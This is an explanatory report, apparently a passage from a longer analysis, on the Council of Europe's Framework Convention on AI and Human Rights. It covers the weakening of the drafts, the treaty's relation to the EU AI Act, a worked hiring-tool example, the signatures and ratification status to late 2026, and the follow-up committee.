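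The drafts support this only in part. Stoyanova identifies several specific duties that were in the first draft of 2022 but had been removed by July 2023. The first draft gave people affected by AI the right to see relevant records, to have human review and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. It required governments to have a legal basis for using AI in the public sector and to consider beforehand whether the use was necessary and proportionate. It also provided for national supervisory authorities with a procedure that could end in a ban. The adopted text requires oversight "mechanisms" that are independent and have adequate powers and resources, but each state decides their role.

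The states therefore had specific wording in front of them from the beginning, and a shortage of time may explain why they could not agree on it. The reasons for each deletion are not public. Stoyanova infers from the shifting vocabulary that the drafters were unsure how human rights law applies to AI. The December 2023 draft refers in different places to "violations" of human rights, "adverse impacts" on them and a "potential to interfere" with them, which are different legal tests. CAHAI had hoped in its feasibility study that a treaty would spell out what existing rights require of AI systems, and Stoyanova concludes that the Convention largely fails to do so.

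### The Convention and the AI Act

Hernández Ramos told the 2024 EuroDIG session that the Convention and the AI Act complement each other, and that without the Act there would have been no Convention. Both define an AI system in almost the same words because they follow the OECD's definition, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which recommends that the EU join the Convention. The main difference is that the AI Act, whose approach comes from product safety law, binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas the Convention relies on states to regulate them.

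The Act also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in recruitment, policing and asylum cases. The Convention's first draft had risk levels too, with bans for the most dangerous systems, but the negotiators removed them early. The adopted treaty applies one set of general duties to every AI system within its scope.

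Stoyanova argues that the Convention's lack of a high-risk category need not mean weaker protection. Under the Act, a system in a sensitive area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. An asylum authority could argue that software which summarises applicants' files merely prepares the decision. If the argument succeeds, most of the Act's duties do not apply. Because the Convention has no such category, the authority's government would still have to assess the risks.

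This is a good argument about who is covered, but it has limits. The Act denies the exemption from its high-risk rules to systems that profile people, which include most software that scores individuals. The Convention's provisions on remedies again require deciding what is "significant", as Stoyanova also notes. A general duty also protects people only as far as somebody enforces it. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's high-risk rules. A party that breaches the Convention faces no fine and no court, though its own oversight body may object. Each party must report on its measures to the others, and parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means.

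Because the treaty overlaps with the EU AI Act, Article 27 provides that parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another, as long as this does not prejudice the treaty's object and purpose or its full application towards other parties. The same applies to other parties bound by those EU rules, which could in time include Norway and Iceland. The clause would have little effect under the European Commission's proposal, in which the EU would become a party and its member states would not join separately.

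Article 3 lets each party choose how to cover private actors, and the proposal comes with a draft declaration of the EU's choice. The EU would undertake to apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. It would do so through the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis", meaning existing EU law such as the rules on data protection, discrimination and political advertising. This is the stricter of the two options, but it would require few changes from the EU, because the Commission considers that existing law already covers most of what the Convention requires. If a later EU government or parliament wanted to weaken those laws, the EU would also have to amend this public commitment.

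In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a measure known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for listed uses would otherwise have applied from August 2026. A year before the amendment, the Commission had based its case on the Act being the main means of carrying out the Convention. If the Convention binds the EU before December 2027, the EU will have to rely for a time on its other laws, which were mostly written without AI in mind.

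### One hiring tool, four employers

In the example of the applicant-ranking tool, much depends on the employer and the country. Suppose a 58-year-old applicant fails to get an interview and suspects the tool marks older people down. Suppose also that the Convention is in force, the EU has joined it with the draft declaration, and a country outside the EU has joined but chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies.

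If the employer is a city in an EU state, the Convention's duties apply in full, since the explanatory report expressly includes municipal bodies among public authorities. In practice the applicant will use EU law. From December 2027 the tool will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it profiles people for recruitment. Its developer will have to manage its risks and check the training data for bias. The city will have to assign people to oversee the tool, tell applicants that it uses it, and assess its impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The applicant will be able to ask the city to explain the tool's role in the decision, and will be able to complain to the authority that supervises compliance with the Act. Until then the applicant must rely on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, and on the EU directive against age discrimination in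 employment.

A private firm in the same EU state will have nearly the same duties. The main exception is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires of public bodies, private providers of public services and a few other users, such as banks that score people's credit. The applicant has the same rights to an explanation and to complain against the firm as against the city.

If the city is in the country outside the EU, the applicant relies more on the Convention itself. The government must ensure that someone assesses the tool's risks and, if it could significantly affect human rights, documents it well enough for the applicant to contest the result. There must also be an authority that will hear the complaint. Stoyanova's point holds here, because these general duties apply without anyone having to show that the tool belongs to a high-risk category. The duty to notify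 may not help, because it covers people "interacting" with an AI system, and an applicant whose form a program ranks in the background arguably isn't. If the government has failed to pass the necessary law, the applicant has no treaty court to turn to. An applicant in a Council of Europe state, but not one in Canada or Japan, might eventually take a human rights claim to the Strasbourg court, which, as Stoyanova notes, often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights.

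Article 33 allows federal states to reserve the right to take on obligations in line with their division of powers, as long as the Convention applies to the central government. If a province controls how its cities hire, and the constitution does not oblige it to legislate, the federal government then only has to inform the province of the treaty's rules, recommend them and encourage the province to act. An applicant for a city job could therefore have only the protection the province chooses to provide.

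The applicant has least to rely on when a private firm in that country uses the tool. A Council of Europe (2025) speech to a business and human rights forum described the Convention as "directly relevant to private actors", but this firm has no duties under it. Its government must address the risks, but under the explanatory report it may do so through "administrative and voluntary measures". This also answers Benedek's question at EuroDIG about self-regulation. A state may use it, but a voluntary scheme that did nothing about the risks would not satisfy the article. The government could, for example, recommend HUDERIA to employers. If the firm ignored the recommendation, the applicant would have only the country's existing employment, discrimination and data protection law. The developer may well have a documented and bias-tested version of the tool, because it needs one to sell in the EU,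 but the Convention would not oblige the firm to buy it.

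## From signature in September 2024 to the end of 2026: a treaty open to the world

As of December 2026 the Convention is not in force, although the four hiring examples assume that it is. It needs five ratifications, and by late October it had one, from the EU. Countries that took no part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty takes effect.

### How a regional treaty admits countries outside Europe

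Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to write the treaty, according to Eunews (2024). Seven are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the others are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), these eleven can sign and ratify the treaty, as member states can. Any other country, such as Brazil or South Korea, needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the treaty has entered into force and only if every party agrees.

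The Convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Three months must then pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. A fifth ratification on 10 December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

Bartholin is not known to have commented publicly on the treaty's global reach. The nearest evidence is still Schneider's statement that the secretariat shared the wish for it. Others have meant different things by "global". PACE counted global reach as part of the treaty's added value. An essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, described a framework for "all countries that share the same values", which is a smaller group. According to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), Allison Peters of the US State Department used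 both senses in a December 2024 speech at a UN forum on internet governance. Peters spoke of a baseline for every country at the forum and of a shared baseline "amongst democracies".

The narrower aim is closer to what the American negotiators had wanted, a common position that would set democracies apart from China. By that standard, China's absence is not a failure, although the treaty leaves out one of the governments whose use of AI most worries human rights groups.

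### The Budapest precedent

Supporters of a global treaty often point to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe also negotiated with non-European states. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, counts 76 parties to the Budapest Convention, many more than the Council of Europe has members. Marc Rotenberg directs CAIDP and took part in drafting the AI treaty.

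The Budapest Convention on cybercrime also started slowly. It opened for signature in November 2001, also needed five ratifications and entered into force in July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. A low count after two years is therefore weak evidence of how many countries will have ratified the AI treaty after twenty. Still, the cybercrime treaty had four ratifications after two years and three months, which is how long the AI treaty has now been open.

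The Budapest Convention also offers governments a practical benefit that the AI treaty does not. A prosecutor can ask another party to preserve or hand over electronic evidence, so every new party makes membership more useful to the others. The AI treaty mostly concerns how a state treats people under its own jurisdiction. If Uruguay ratifies it, Canada gains a like-minded partner but no comparable practical service.

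Peters answered that the AI treaty's follow-up meetings would let governments share good practice, as the cybercrime treaty's meetings do. Schneider agreed that the cooperation around the Budapest Convention had mattered as well as its text. But governments can already exchange experience on AI in Strasbourg as observers, without ratifying anything, so the meetings are a fairly weak reason to join.

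### The signatures and the EU's ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's public treaty register listed 20 states and the EU as signatories of the Convention (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024, in Vilnius | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States, EU |
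| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

The only ratification on the register is the EU's, on 15 May 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the Convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

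According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the treaty has 21 signatories, "including all G7 members". The G7 claim is correct only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, because no EU member state has signed separately. Counted the same way, the signatures cover 42 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

The EU took almost a year to ratify the treaty. The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025, and it needed the approval of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council of the EU, according to CADE's *EU moves to ratify international treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025). The Parliament had consented by mid-April 2026, when the EU told a meeting in Strasbourg that it expected to complete ratification within a month. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report*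 (2026) for that meeting adds that the EU then ratified the treaty in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, during the foreign ministers' annual session.

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, as the Commission had proposed. The draft declaration had named other EU laws alongside the AI Act as a means of doing this, but the final version says only that those laws "may also apply". The final version therefore relies more heavily on the Act, whose high-risk duties the EU has since postponed. Norway also declared, when it signed, that it would apply the obligations to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be.

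Because the EU ratified without its member states, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are not expected to ratify separately. The three members that the treaty still needs must come from the other 19. At the April meeting, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were working to speed up ratification. If all three succeeded, the Convention would have four ratifications, but only Moldova's would be from a Council of Europe member. It would still need two more members, such as Norway and the United Kingdom.

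### The United States after the change of government

A month before the Trump administration took office, Peters said that the American priorities reflected in the treaty were "bipartisan in nature" and would continue under the new government. A year later, *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a brief from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, called American ratification under Trump "highly unlikely". The brief is by Hoxtell, whose interviews are the main source on the closed negotiations.

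The American signature remains on the register, and the administration has made no known statement on the treaty, but its attendance at meetings suggests little interest. In December 2021, two officials from the White House science office attended the last meeting of the preparatory committee. The only American on the Council of Europe's published participants' list for the April 2026 meeting was an economic assistant from the US observer office in Strasbourg.

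The United States has not withdrawn from all of the organisation's digital work. The Council of Europe's *Speakers*, a list for its 2026 cybercrime conference, includes four officials from the US Justice Department. The contrast with the AI committee suggests that Washington continues to take part where it gets practical help with investigations, although a conference for prosecutors would attract more of them than an AI committee in any case.

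GPPi also feared that other countries would follow Washington and avoid the treaty, but ten states have signed since Trump took office in January 2025, including Canada and Japan, which had supported the American position on companies. Ratification is a better test than signature because it usually requires parliamentary time and sometimes a change in the law.

### What the parties can do about a government that falls short

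Once the Convention is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments and help settle disputes.

If a party relied on a voluntary code for companies and its report showed that hardly any company followed it, the other parties could question the government and recommend something firmer, but they could not impose a penalty. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, but that rule was not written for a government that merely neglects its duties on AI.

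GPPi concludes that the treaty lacks a clearly defined compliance mechanism and leaves the Conference to design one. It recommends publishing the national reports and the Conference's assessments of them, giving civil society a formal way to contribute, and reviewing how each country applies the treaty. It warns that strict reporting could deter countries that are considering whether to join. Publication is probably the most important of these proposals, because a recommendation that only other governments can read would put little pressure on the country receiving it.

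The first parties will settle these questions, since they must agree the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force. They are likely to disagree over votes. According to CADE, the Commission wants the EU's voting rights to be proportional to its number of member states. With 27 votes in a body that might begin with five or six parties, the EU could outvote all the others together. If the others refuse, the Commission may propose that EU member states also join individually.

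### The new committee and Bartholin's new post

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the "custodian" of the Convention. For now this mostly means encouraging governments to ratify and developing the practical guidance for HUDERIA. The committee first met on 15–17 April 2026 and elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. Members discussed whether to work only on AI or also on technologies such as quantum computing and neurotechnology. Covering more technologies would leave less time for the treaty.

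The committee heard that nearly a hundred events and other activities had promoted the Convention since the CAI's last plenary. No state had ratified it by then.

The CDNET kept access open to civil society, admitting 24 organisations that had observed its predecessor, the CAI, and ten new ones. Turkey objected to another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee unanimously accepted the objection, but the Netherlands reopened the case the next day. The members could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed the decision until June, which kept the group out for at least several weeks.

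Bartholin did not move to the new committee. The April participants' list names Albina Ovcearenco as its secretary and does not mention Bartholin. In a note on a UN forum in Geneva, the Council of Europe (2026) also calls Ovcearenco head of the Digital Development Unit, Bartholin's former post. The programme for the Venice panel of May 2025 gave Bartholin that title, so the change probably came between then and April 2026.

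Bartholin now heads the division "Countering FIMI and Hybrid Threats", according to the speakers' list for the cybercrime conference. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, such as a covert campaign by one state to influence another's election. Hybrid threats combine such campaigns with other hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks or sabotage. The job is closer to Bartholin's earlier work on terrorism than to general AI policy, though it overlaps with the Convention's duty to protect public debate. Other officials now present the treaty abroad. Matthias Kloth, who heads the department for digital governance and sport, spoke for it at the AI for Good meeting in 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

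### Whether the wide membership has come about

The negotiators weakened the rules on companies to keep more states in the treaty. This secured the signatures of all five states that had threatened to stay out, including the United States. None of the five had ratified the treaty by late October 2026, so for now their only obligation under it is to avoid defeating its purpose.

Six of the eleven non-members that negotiated the treaty have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. A government's praise for the treaty has not reliably shown whether it would sign. At the December 2024 session, Australia's cyber ambassador, Brendan Dowling, said the treaty struck the right balance and would not stifle innovation. At the same session, Işıl Selen Denemeç, a Turkish official, described the laws and guidelines Turkey planned to use to address the challenges of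 AI. Turkey later sent a large delegation to the CDNET, and Denemeç won a seat on its bureau, but Turkey has not signed the treaty either.

Other large countries are harder to bring in. GPPi notes that China, India, Russia and most of the Global South did not take part in the negotiations. Russia had worked only on the preparatory papers. None of the three can join without the unanimous consent of the parties, and it is hard to imagine Russia getting it while Ukraine is a signatory and likely to become a party.

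Countries elsewhere have shown some interest. South Korea and Egypt have asked to observe the CDNET, and both told the April meeting that they saw the Convention as a useful reference for their own policies. Brazil, Ghana, Cameroon and Cabo Verde took part as observers. Some of their delegates came from the cybercrime field, including a Brazilian prosecutor and an official from Ghana's cyber security authority, so the network around the Budapest Convention may be helping to recruit for the AI treaty. But a government can borrow the Convention's ideas, or use HUDERIA, without accepting any obligation.

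GPPi thought in December 2025 that the Convention would probably get its five ratifications, and that remains plausible with 20 states still able to provide them. The Convention would then be a working treaty among European countries and perhaps a few others, well short of the global reach that Schneider gave as the reason for compromise. So far, the concession on companies has not led any additional country to become bound by the treaty. The EU, the only signatory to have ratified, has chosen to apply the treaty's obligations to companies anyway.
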